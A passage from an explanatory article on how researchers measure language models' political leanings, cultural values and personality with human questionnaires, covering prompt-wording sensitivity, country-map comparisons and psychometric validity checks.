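Röttger and colleagues then wrote ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition", and left everything else unchanged. They tested the versions on Mistral 7b v0.1 and GPT-3.5, the two models that gave the most valid replies under forced choice.

Both axes of the test run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian positions at the negative end. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on a statement and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statement and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to "state your opinion". Each model's two scores are about three points apart, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020.

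Of each model's two results, the one obtained with "perceives" was further left for Mistral and further right for GPT-3.5, so using that wording for both models widened the gap between them. Researchers could have compared models safely by using one wording for all of them if every model had shifted in the same direction.

These shifts also give a rough check on the invented standard deviation of 0.8. Between the two most extreme of ten wordings, GPT-3.5 moved 2.5 points on the social axis, which is 20 points wide. The same share of a scale from 1 to 7 would be 0.75 points, so a standard deviation near 0.25 would be more realistic. At that value, ten runs of one wording give an error of 0.25, and one run of each of ten wordings gives 0.09. The error is smaller than in the first example, but it still comes almost entirely from the wording.

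Some individual answers reversed when the wording of the prompt changed. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when prompted for its "thoughts", and disagreed when prompted for its "view". Such reversals occurred on 23 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral.

In a last experiment, the researchers removed the four options and asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece that took a clear stance. GPT-4 then classified whether each text agreed with the statement, and its labels matched human labels in at least 99% of a sample of 200. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and no statement showed the reverse pattern.

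Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. The one-way movement suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the shift, because the models tended to agree when they picked an option and to disagree when they wrote an essay. That would change the Political Compass score even if no political leaning had changed, unless left-leaning and right-leaning statements balanced exactly. Asking for free text instead of a choice between options made the answers only slightly more consistent across wordings. GPT-3.5 still contradicted itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10.

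### Are newer models steadier?

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Later tests have had more mixed results, and the most favourable come from Unslop.run, a small laboratory that develops tools for detecting AI-written text. In July 2026 it reported on 16 models, including Claude Fable, Grok 4.5 and three versions of GPT. Antipov (2026) reports in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* that each model took the Political Compass Test 30 times in the standard form and 30 times with the statements reversed, so that a claim that the rich pay too much tax became a claim that they pay too little. Bug reports in *AI modeli su ljevičari, uglavnom. Da, to se odnosi i na Groka* that each model also took the test once with the questions shuffled.

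Fifteen of the models scored in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart every time, well away from its borders. Scores varied by 0.2 to 1.2 points between repeated runs, and reversing the statements or changing the question order made no noticeable difference. Reversal is a demanding check because a model that agrees with everything would move from one side of the chart to the other. Röttger and colleagues report that when another team tested GPT-3.5 with negated statements in early 2023, the model scored much closer to the centre than on the original test. The newer models seem to handle reversal more consistently.

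The reports on the July test describe shuffling the questions, but they don't mention shuffling the answer options or rewording the instruction. Rewording the instruction moved Mistral and GPT-3.5 by three points. Landing in the same quarter is also an easy standard to meet, since both of those older models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. The laboratory's author warned that the work was not scientifically rigorous, and he had to reconstruct the scoring because the makers of the test do not publish it.

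Grok 4.5 was the exception, and its results show a weakness of averages. It favoured free markets in about half of its runs, and in the rest it was on the left, like the other models. Its average fell slightly left of centre, between the two positions it took. Its answers were consistent within each run, which suggests that the statements were sent in one conversation and an early answer influenced the later ones. If a program sent each statement in a separate call, as the Ethics Engine does, left-wing and right-wing answers would probably mix within every run. The average would then be near the centre each time, with a small standard deviation, and Grok would look consistently moderate.

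A larger audit also suggests that answers are stable, at least for comparing models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires under several prompt variants. More than 90% of the variance in scores came from differences between models. But this percentage depends on how far apart the models are. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points between models and 0.8 between prompts, models account for 2.4² ÷ (2.4² + 0.8²), or 90%, of the variance. A researcher could then tell a far-left model from a centrist one with any of the prompts, but two models half a point apart could swap ranks when the wording changed.

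Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) altered both the questions and the answer options of the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and gave the modified survey to several models. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), the models' answers were still significantly sensitive to these changes, in patterns that resembled human response biases. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had concluded that models' biases did not resemble people's, since their models favoured the letter A even when it was not the first option. If the later finding holds up, survey methods that correct for human biases may work better on models than the earlier studies suggested, but relying on a single wording would be no safer.

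### Steady on some topics

A single figure for a whole questionnaire hides large differences between its questions. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put each of 249 questions from the World Values Survey in eight different prompts. All eight gave the same result on 43.7% of the questions, and the answers were inconsistent on the other 56.3%. Most of the disagreement was mild. For 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it. The researchers therefore recommend averaging over the eight prompts, which is reasonable for small shifts along a scale but would hide a split like Grok's.

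The Political Compass results show the same unevenness. Mistral never contradicted itself on 48 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 on 39. In the July 2026 test, every model rejected racial superiority and eugenics, including Grok, whose answers on economics shifted between two positions. Developers probably train models much harder to avoid racist answers than to take a particular view of markets, which would explain why answers about race are steadier, but none of these studies tested that explanation. Familiarity could also contribute, since the Political Compass has been online for 25 years and its statements may well be in the training text.

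A survey should therefore report how stable the answers to each item are, and a program makes this practical. Testing the 61 authoritarianism items with ten wordings of the instruction and two directions of the answer scale requires 1,220 calls per model and persona. That takes around seven minutes at the Ethics Engine's rate of about three answers a second. Typing the same questions by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take ten hours, and few researchers would do it. A manual assessment usually relies on whatever wording the researcher chose, so the same error can affect it, and the researcher is less likely to notice.

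## What follows when a model's answers match those of a human population?

Even a perfectly stable score is hard to interpret on its own. An average of 2.1 on a seven-point scale could be unusual or ordinary, depending on how people answer the same questions. Many researchers therefore give models a social survey that thousands of people have already taken, and look for the countries or groups whose answers are closest. A program can administer the survey and calculate the closest match, but the conclusion that a model "has Western values" is an interpretation of that result and is much less certain.

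### Placing models on a map of countries

The best-known comparison uses the World Values Survey and a chart that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from it. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of minorities and concern for civil rights. The vertical axis runs from traditional views of religion and family to secular ones. Each country is a point on the chart.

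The point's position depends on the answers to only ten questions. The questions, listed in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and personal autonomy. Nguyen and Ahmad average each country's answers and use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums that best spread out their 88 countries. They then apply the same weights to a model's answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler rule that gives every component of an axis equal weight, so a model's exact coordinates also depend on the scoring method.

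According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, The Economist gave the survey to 25 models in 2026. All but one fell in the self-expression half of the map, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went beyond even Sweden. The exception was Talkie, which was trained on texts published before 1931 and was more conservative than the others. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries, and even Talkie was less traditional than those two regions.

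A position beyond Sweden sounds more extreme than it is, because the comparison is between one respondent and an average. Suppose 80% of Swedes answered 10 on a ten-point question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, and 20% answered 5. Sweden's average would be 9. A model that always answered 10 would land beyond Sweden, even though 80% of Swedes gave the same answer. Nguyen and Ahmad report that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini did answer 10 on this question every time.

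The map also leaves out much of what people mean by "conservative". In The Economist's test, Grok 4.2 was the most conservative model and the only one to deny that tighter controls on buying guns could make the United States safer. It was still in the self-expression half of the map, which is based on ten questions, none of them about gun control.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models and could place only ten on the map, all in the self-expression half. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Developers often train models to be careful with the topics on which countries differ most, so the models missing from a map are unlikely to be a random selection.

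### Agreement with 50,116 Europeans

A country's average answer hides disagreement among its people, so *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared models with individual respondents. It used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which has answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers, at Ghent University, avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and published results in training, so a match could come from memorization.

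They put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten models, counting Mistral Medium 3.5 twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning. Each model received the questions 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted. For each person and question they calculated:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

If a person answers 4 on a five-point scale and the model answers 1, their agreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Even opposite answers, 1 and 5, have an agreement of 0.2. A person's score for a model is their average agreement over all the questions that every model answered.

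Average agreement ran from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages are not a reliable ranking of how well the models represent Europeans, because a model can raise its score by choosing the midpoint. If people spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 gets 0.76, and one that always answers 1 gets 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest averages, both tended to choose the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues checked whether such habits could also explain the differences between groups of people. They concluded that the habits could not account for the main findings, though they may have contributed for these two models.

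Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09. No social characteristic produced a gap that large, but agreement was higher among people with more education and more comfortable incomes, and Protestants scored about 0.05 above Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. The differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted respondents so that every country had a similar social mix.

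Still, a person's country only weakly predicted how much they agreed with a model. Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in agreement scores, so at least 72% of the variation was among people living in the same country. A typical Swede agrees with these models more than a typical Bulgarian does, but many Bulgarians must agree with them more than many Swedes do. Adding 15 characteristics such as education, income and religion raised the explained share to 42.8% at most.

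The result also depends on which questions are counted as being about values. Twenty-one of the 47 describe an imaginary person and ask how similar the respondent is, a method based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on these questions. The full set includes practical disputes, such as adoption by gay couples and European unification, where national politics probably has more influence. A model's answers could therefore match a Bulgarian's on basic values but still seem unlike a Bulgarian's overall because they differ on a few contested policies.

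### Models as stand-ins for people

Other researchers use the same surveys because they want a model to replace the respondents. They give the model a persona prompt or tell it to answer for a given country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, models answered for particular countries in particular survey years. A good match for Sweden, for example, would show that a model can reproduce how Swedes answered in a certain year, which is knowledge about Sweden and not evidence that the model leans towards Swedish views when nobody mentions Sweden.

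Describing a model and simulating a human population require different kinds of validity. A researcher who describes a model needs its answers to reflect some tendency of the model itself. For simulation, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, call synthetic answers valid for a use if they support the same interpretations as human answers. A pollster who wants to know what Lithuanian employees think needs answers that are valid in this second sense, and has no reason to care about the model's own tendencies.

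Language models have so far done poorly at simulating respondents to the World Values Survey. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with human respondents and found statistically significant differences in 94.4% of 90 comparisons. Even small and skewed samples of real people usually came closer to the population than the models did. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models that gave a single answer for each respondent were 13.9 to 21.8 percentage points less accurate than a simple prediction from demographic data. These failures aren't evidence against surveys of a model's own answers, since a model can simulate other people poorly and still give consistent answers of its own.

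### Three measures of a match

Whatever their purpose, researchers must decide what counts as a close match between a model's answers and a population's. Jindřich Libovický of Charles University in Prague compares three measures of closeness in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*.

 In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický of Charles University in Prague compares three measures.

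Mean squared difference uses only averages. The researcher rescales every answer from 0 to 1, subtracts the population's average from the model's on each question, squares the result, and takes the mean over all questions. If the model averages 0.6 on a question and people average 0.5, the squared difference for that question is 0.01.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole distributions of answers, so it can detect that a population split between 1 and 10 differs from a model that always answers near the middle. For one question it is the sum, over all answer options, of

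p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p and q are the shares of the two distributions that fall on an option. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If half of the people say yes and the model says yes in 90% of its runs, the result is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Swapping the model and the people gives 0.37, so a study has to state which comes first.

Both measures take one question at a time, but people's answers to different questions are often related. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society, for example, is also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický's own measure, self-correlation distance, compares these relationships in the survey and the model. It uses the correlation between every pair of questions, calculated across people for the survey and across repeated runs for the model. The distance is the square root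 of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of correlations. The published values appear to be rescaled, because 143 questions would otherwise give much larger numbers, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

In a toy example with the two questions about religion and mothers, half of the people answer yes to both and half answer no to both. The model always answers yes to exactly one, choosing each question equally often. The people and the model both answer yes to each question half the time, but the first two measures miss the difference in how they combine their answers.

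| Religion, mothers | People | Model's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 0% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 50% |
| No, yes | 0% | 50% |
| No, no | 50% | 0% |

Half of the people and half of the model's runs answer yes to each of the two questions, so the mean squared difference and the KL divergence are both zero. But each person gives the same answer to both questions, while each run answers yes to one and no to the other, so no run gives the same pair of answers as any person. The correlation between the questions is therefore +1 for the people and −1 for the model. Without rescaling, the self-correlation distance is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, the largest possible for two questions.

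### One model, two nearest countries

Libovický asked four open models 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He had made some questions less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life", so the models and the people did not answer quite the same questions.

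Each model answered both with a number alone and with step-by-step reasoning before the number. He used both greedy decoding and sampling. He put all the questions into one conversation and treated each sampled conversation as one respondent, which makes the correlations meaningful. With separate calls, as in the Ethics Engine, any correlation across runs would be accidental.

The table gives the mean squared difference from the American averages for the English questions. The last column gives the self-correlation distance for sampled answers in which the reasoning comes first.

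| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.25 |

When Mistral reasoned before answering, its difference was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 15% and 43% of the answer scale. The difference between Britain and Czechia is also 0.022, and the largest between any two of the six countries is 0.069, for Germany and Iran. Depending on the decoding method, the same model given the same questions therefore looks either like a Western country or unlike any country in the study.

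Even the country closest to Mistral depended on the decoding method. With sampling, Mistral was closest to the United States and farthest from Iran. With greedy decoding, it was closest to China, at 0.152, and farthest from the United States. Researchers who reported only one of these runs could have described the model as American or, with less confidence, as Chinese.

Sampling gave a smaller difference than greedy decoding in all eight comparisons in the table. This may be partly due to the effect that put two models beyond Sweden. A greedy run is a single respondent, whereas an average over many sampled runs tends to move towards the middle of the scale, where most population averages lie. The closer match would then result partly from averaging and partly from the model's opinions. Libovický recommends reasoning first and at least 100 samples, because this is closer to how people use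 models and gives steadier estimates. These are better reasons than the closeness of the match, which got worse for EuroLLM when it reasoned before giving sampled answers.

Mistral's best result on averages came with a poor result on correlations. Its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between the six human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. A model with no correlations at all would differ from Americans by at most 1.66, the size of the American correlation table on the same measure. Mistral's correlations were therefore hardly closer to the American ones than no correlations would have been. They were also too strong overall, as if each run had simulated one simple type of person throughout.

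Libovický reports that, paradoxically, the settings with the best averages often have the worst correlations. Mistral fits this pattern, since reasoning brought its sampled averages closer to the American ones but its self-correlation distance rose from 1.17 to 1.62. Qwen, however, improved on both measures. Given these mixed results, a researcher cannot safely infer one kind of match from the other.

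These are small models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Some newer models may instead have the problem that their answers vary too little. In the Ghent study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 77% of the questions it answered, although DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. When a model's answers never vary, there is no correlation to calculate, and the model can match a population's average but not the variation within it.

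Larger studies of simulated respondents have found a milder form of the toy case's mismatch. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text, against 263 Lithuanian employees. The probabilities, averaged over respondents, were close to the human distributions. But 33 of 47 ordinary language models reproduced the correlations between items better than any decision model, perhaps because they answered all 68 items in one text, so each answer could depend on earlier ones. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) had more success by assigning different values to each simulated person in the prompt. All its models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between values well. Because the variety came from the prompts, this is evidence that models can simulate people, not that the models' own answers follow a human-like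 pattern.

### Reading a position on the map

Under the usual English prompts, most models give more tolerant and secular answers than people do in most countries. This broad result is fairly secure, since The Economist's test and Nguyen and Ahmad's both found it, using different models. Finer distinctions are much less secure, because changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 map units, about as far as some countries lie from each other.

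A model's position on the map doesn't show how it would answer questions outside the survey. Two models can have the same position and still disagree on several of the ten questions used to calculate it. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. When models and countries were grouped by only a few cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random. The paper also cites an earlier finding that two OpenAI models gave mostly liberal answers but conservative ones on religion.

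The map also doesn't show where a model's answers come from. Il Post takes Talkie as evidence that the training text matters, and it is good evidence, because Talkie was trained on nothing written after 1930. Nguyen and Ahmad are more sceptical, because three Chinese Qwen models also landed in the self-expression half. They suspect that using a short survey in English accounts for part of the Western tilt. The two views are compatible, since a developer's nationality is a poor guide to what text its models were trained on. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the training text from that of later training on human preferences.

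*Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, a 2026 post by a researcher who has developed such a benchmark, suggests that regulators regularly compare models' answers with World Values Survey data and ask companies whether their systems fit the values of particular countries. Automated surveys could make the comparisons well if the prompts and settings stayed fixed, because a large shift between two versions of a model would be worth investigating. But a model's distance from a country's average can't show whether the model fits that country's values. Using it that way treats the average as the view of the country's people and assumes that the model's survey answers carry over to the advice it gives, which is a separate question. A regulator in Bulgaria would learn more from a list of the questions on which a model disagrees with most Bulgarians than from its distance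 to the Bulgarian average.

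## Does a human questionnaire measure the same thing in a model?

Comparing a model with Swedes or Bulgarians assumes that a questionnaire measures the same thing in both. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which covers the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, includes a description of someone who tries hard not to get sick. People who see themselves in it tend to care about security in other ways too, so their answers count towards a security score. A language model has no health to protect, but it still gives a number, which the program adds to a security score. The researcher has to decide whether "security" is the right name for what that score measures in a model.

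### How a questionnaire earns its validity in people

Psychologists give a new questionnaire to many people and study the pattern of their answers. People who agree with one item for a construct should tend to agree with the others. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A long questionnaire can look consistent even when its items are only weakly correlated. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.81, which is above the usual minimum of 0.70. Two items with the same correlation have an alpha of only 0.46.

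*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* lists further checks that a personality questionnaire normally has to pass. Its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of unrelated constructs (discriminant validity). If an extraversion score correlated as strongly with a conscientiousness test as with another extraversion test, nobody could say which trait it measured. Psychologists also check whether scores correlate with behavior or other outcomes that theory links to the trait.

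All of this evidence comes from differences between people. Talkative people are usually outgoing as well, and psychologists infer a common disposition behind both. A model's answers could show the same correlation simply because its training text describes talkative people as outgoing. Evidence from people can't show which explanation is true of a model, so researchers have to repeat the checks on models.

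### The case for transfer

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using human questionnaires on models. It assumes that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the personalities and values of the people who wrote the training text. That assumption is a reason to try the questionnaires, but it doesn't show that they are valid for models.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran the checks on 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. One model is only one respondent, so they varied the prompts to simulate more. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

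Each simulated respondent answered 419 items from two questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), with 300 and 44 items, and from 11 tests of related constructs such as aggression and creativity. For each item, the program recorded the answer option with the highest log-probability.

The table shows the correlation between the two personality questionnaires' scores for the same trait, averaged over the five traits. The last column shows how far that correlation exceeded the correlations between different traits. Serapio-García and colleagues required a margin of at least 0.40.

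| Model | Type | Same trait, two questionnaires | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | Base | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.28 |
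| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

All six base models failed. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, results generally improved with size, and five reached the required margin. Alpha followed the same pattern. It averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B but fell between −0.55 and 0.67 for its base version.

GPT-3.5's scores on the two questionnaires agreed well, but its margin of 0.28 means that scores for supposedly different traits still had an average correlation of about 0.56, ignoring sign. In people, the Big Five are only weakly related. GPT-3.5's answers may have partly reflected a general idea of good character, which would raise its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores together.

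In the larger instruction-tuned models, personality scores also correlated with other constructs much as they do in humans. Agreeable personas scored low on aggression, and in Flan-PaLM 540B conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement. But the 11 tests of these other constructs were questionnaires too, so these results mostly compare one self-report with another. In a separate experiment, the researchers set personalities by prompt and found that they also showed in generated social media posts.

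The results are good evidence that a large instruction-tuned model can keep a simulated character consistent across hundreds of items. They are weaker evidence about the model's own tendencies because, as in *Teaching Values to Machines*, the variation came from the prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding help models emulate personality.

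The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), claims reliability and validity for some models "under specific prompting configurations". A survey that used a different prompt, or none of the 50 self-descriptions, would need its own evidence of reliability and validity.

### Building items from ordinary requests

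To test whether a score reflects more than skill at answering questionnaires, researchers need another measure of the same construct. To build one for *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) selected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts or the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o then wrote five different answers to each, making 520 question-answer pairs.

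The researchers used ratings from 681 people to decide which value each answer expressed. About 46 people rated each answer on how similar it was to their own thoughts. The same people then filled in short questionnaires on values and personality, which came last so that they would not influence the ratings. An answer became a benevolence item, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

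This ties the items to values that the raters reported holding, rather than to an annotator's impression of the text. But it can produce many false links, because 520 answers and 15 constructs make 7,800 correlations. With 46 raters, a positive correlation of 0.3 or more arises by chance in about 2% of cases, so about 170 pairings would reach that threshold even if none of the links were real. The later study described below used 514 pairings, so as many as a third of them could be accidental.

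Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the answers on a six-point scale, as the people had done. Alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, which they take as evidence of reliability. But power has unusually many items. With 64 items, as in the later study, an alpha of 0.96 requires an average correlation between items of only 0.27, and a general tendency to give high ratings could produce much of that correlation.

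### Two profiles of the same model

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same 520 pairs without asking for ratings. They tested eight open models, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. Each model took two questionnaires on Schwartz's values, with 40 and 21 items, and two on the Big Five, with 44 and 10 items. The researchers averaged over both directions of the answer scale.

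For the second profile, the program presented each question as an ordinary request and calculated the log-probability of every prepared answer. To score benevolence, for example, it averaged the log-probabilities of the benevolent answers to each question, then averaged across questions. Qwen 2.5 72B scored −161.8 on benevolence and −204.9 on hedonism, so its benevolent answers were more probable on average than its hedonistic ones. The absolute numbers mean little, and Song and colleagues compare only the order of the constructs.

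They measure agreement between two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of constructs. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. With only five traits, swapping the first and last moves the result from 1 to −0.6, so a single model's trait result is not very informative. The averages over eight models are more useful.

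| Comparison | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Values: long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Values: prepared answers and long questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Values: prepared answers and short questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Traits: long and short questionnaire | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Traits: prepared answers and long questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Traits: prepared answers and short questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

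The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than with the prepared answers, and the gap was statistically significant under both scoring rules. The gap makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones. Agreement between the questionnaires and the prepared answers also varied between models. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the prepared answers correlated with the four questionnaires at 0.64 to 0.90, while for Gemma 3 27B the two trait correlations were −0.50 and −0.80.

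The second column of numbers shows a weakness in the new measure, which scores long answers lower because a total log-probability falls with every extra token. If the average token has a probability of 0.3, or a log-probability of about −1.2, another 30 tokens lower the total by about 36, compared with a whole gap of 43 between benevolence and hedonism in Qwen 2.5 72B. Averaging per token removes this penalty, but it also reorders the values enough to eliminate the small positive agreement.

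The values are also measured with different questions, between 9 and 45 for each value, and the formula doesn't adjust for questions whose answers are all improbable. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from noise in the new measure. Song and colleagues have good reason to doubt the questionnaire profile, but treating the log-probability profile as the true one would be risky.

The researchers also checked whether the two kinds of measure are related in people. In data from the original raters, people gave higher ratings to answers that matched their questionnaire profiles, even when the researchers had used other raters to identify the items. The link was very weak, with partial correlations of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for traits. These correlations are for single ratings, which are noisy, so they don't show how closely a model's two averaged profiles should agree.

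The fixed answers also limit the method. Song and colleagues had each model write ten answers to every question, then ranked these and the five prepared answers by probability. For both Gemma models, the highest-ranked prepared answer typically came eleventh, behind all ten of the model's own, whereas for GPT-OSS 120B it typically came first. The Gemma profiles therefore describe preferences among answers that those models would rarely write. The method also requires log-probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide to outside researchers, so the study covers no closed models, though developers could run the same test internally.

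### Why the items go together

Researchers studying reliability often treat similar answers to similar items as a sign of a stable disposition. Song and colleagues tested this with eta-squared, the share of the variation in item scores that the construct accounts for. Suppose a questionnaire has two items for kindness and two for ambition. If a model answers 5 and 5 on kindness and 2 and 2 on ambition, eta-squared is 1. If it answers 5 and 2 on each, eta-squared is 0. Some grouping occurs by chance, especially when each construct has few items, so each result needs its own baseline.

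| Scores | Values | Chance level | Traits | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' questionnaire answers | 0.526 | 0.231 | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Models' log-probabilities for prepared answers | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| People's ratings of the prepared answers | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

The models' questionnaire answers formed clear groups, but their log-probabilities formed none. The human ratings show that the prepared answers can reveal some structure in values, though much less than a questionnaire does. For traits, the human result was not statistically significant, so the models' failure to show trait structure on these items is weak evidence that they lack it.

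Song and colleagues think the questionnaire items go together because their wording reveals the construct. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" almost names agreeableness, whereas one of the prepared items for that trait is about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given construct, the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the prepared items. Answering yes every time would have scored about 0.12 on the prepared items. The models may have failed on these items because of the subtle wording or because of the accidental links among the items.

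To test their explanation, they rewrote all 84 items of the two long questionnaires. For example, "Is relaxed, handles stress well" became "sleeps soundly the night before a big exam or presentation". Eta-squared for traits fell from 0.492 to 0.241, with decreases in all eight models. For values it fell from 0.526 to 0.432, but only five models showed a decrease, which is suggestive at best. Agreement with the log-probability profiles rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits.

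The experiment supports their explanation, at least for personality, but the rewriting changed more than the cues. The new items are more specific, and some describe things a model doesn't do, such as sleeping or taking exams. Song and colleagues report no human answers to the new items, so we don't know how much less consistent people's answers would have been. The new sentences are also unlikely to be in any training data, so the drop in consistency could partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

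A comparison of four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models points in the same direction. With tuning, eta-squared rose from 0.417 to 0.613 on the original value items but barely changed on the rewritten ones, from 0.453 to 0.447. Four pairs are too few for conventional statistical significance, and the personality items showed no consistent pattern. Still, the result suggests another explanation for the strong scores that Serapio-García and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. Tuning may have made those models better at giving the answers that obvious items call for, without giving them a more stable character.

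### Personas that change the score

The same problem affects surveys that use models in place of people. Song and colleagues gave seven of the models eight persona prompts, covering two groups each for gender, age, politics and education. They compared the resulting changes in values with real differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes and the real differences point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

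On the long questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.60, ranging from 0.06 for the female persona to 0.95 for the persona aged 20 to 39. The questionnaires also exaggerated the differences, with relative changes more than three times as large as in people. For the prepared answers, the average similarity was −0.03.

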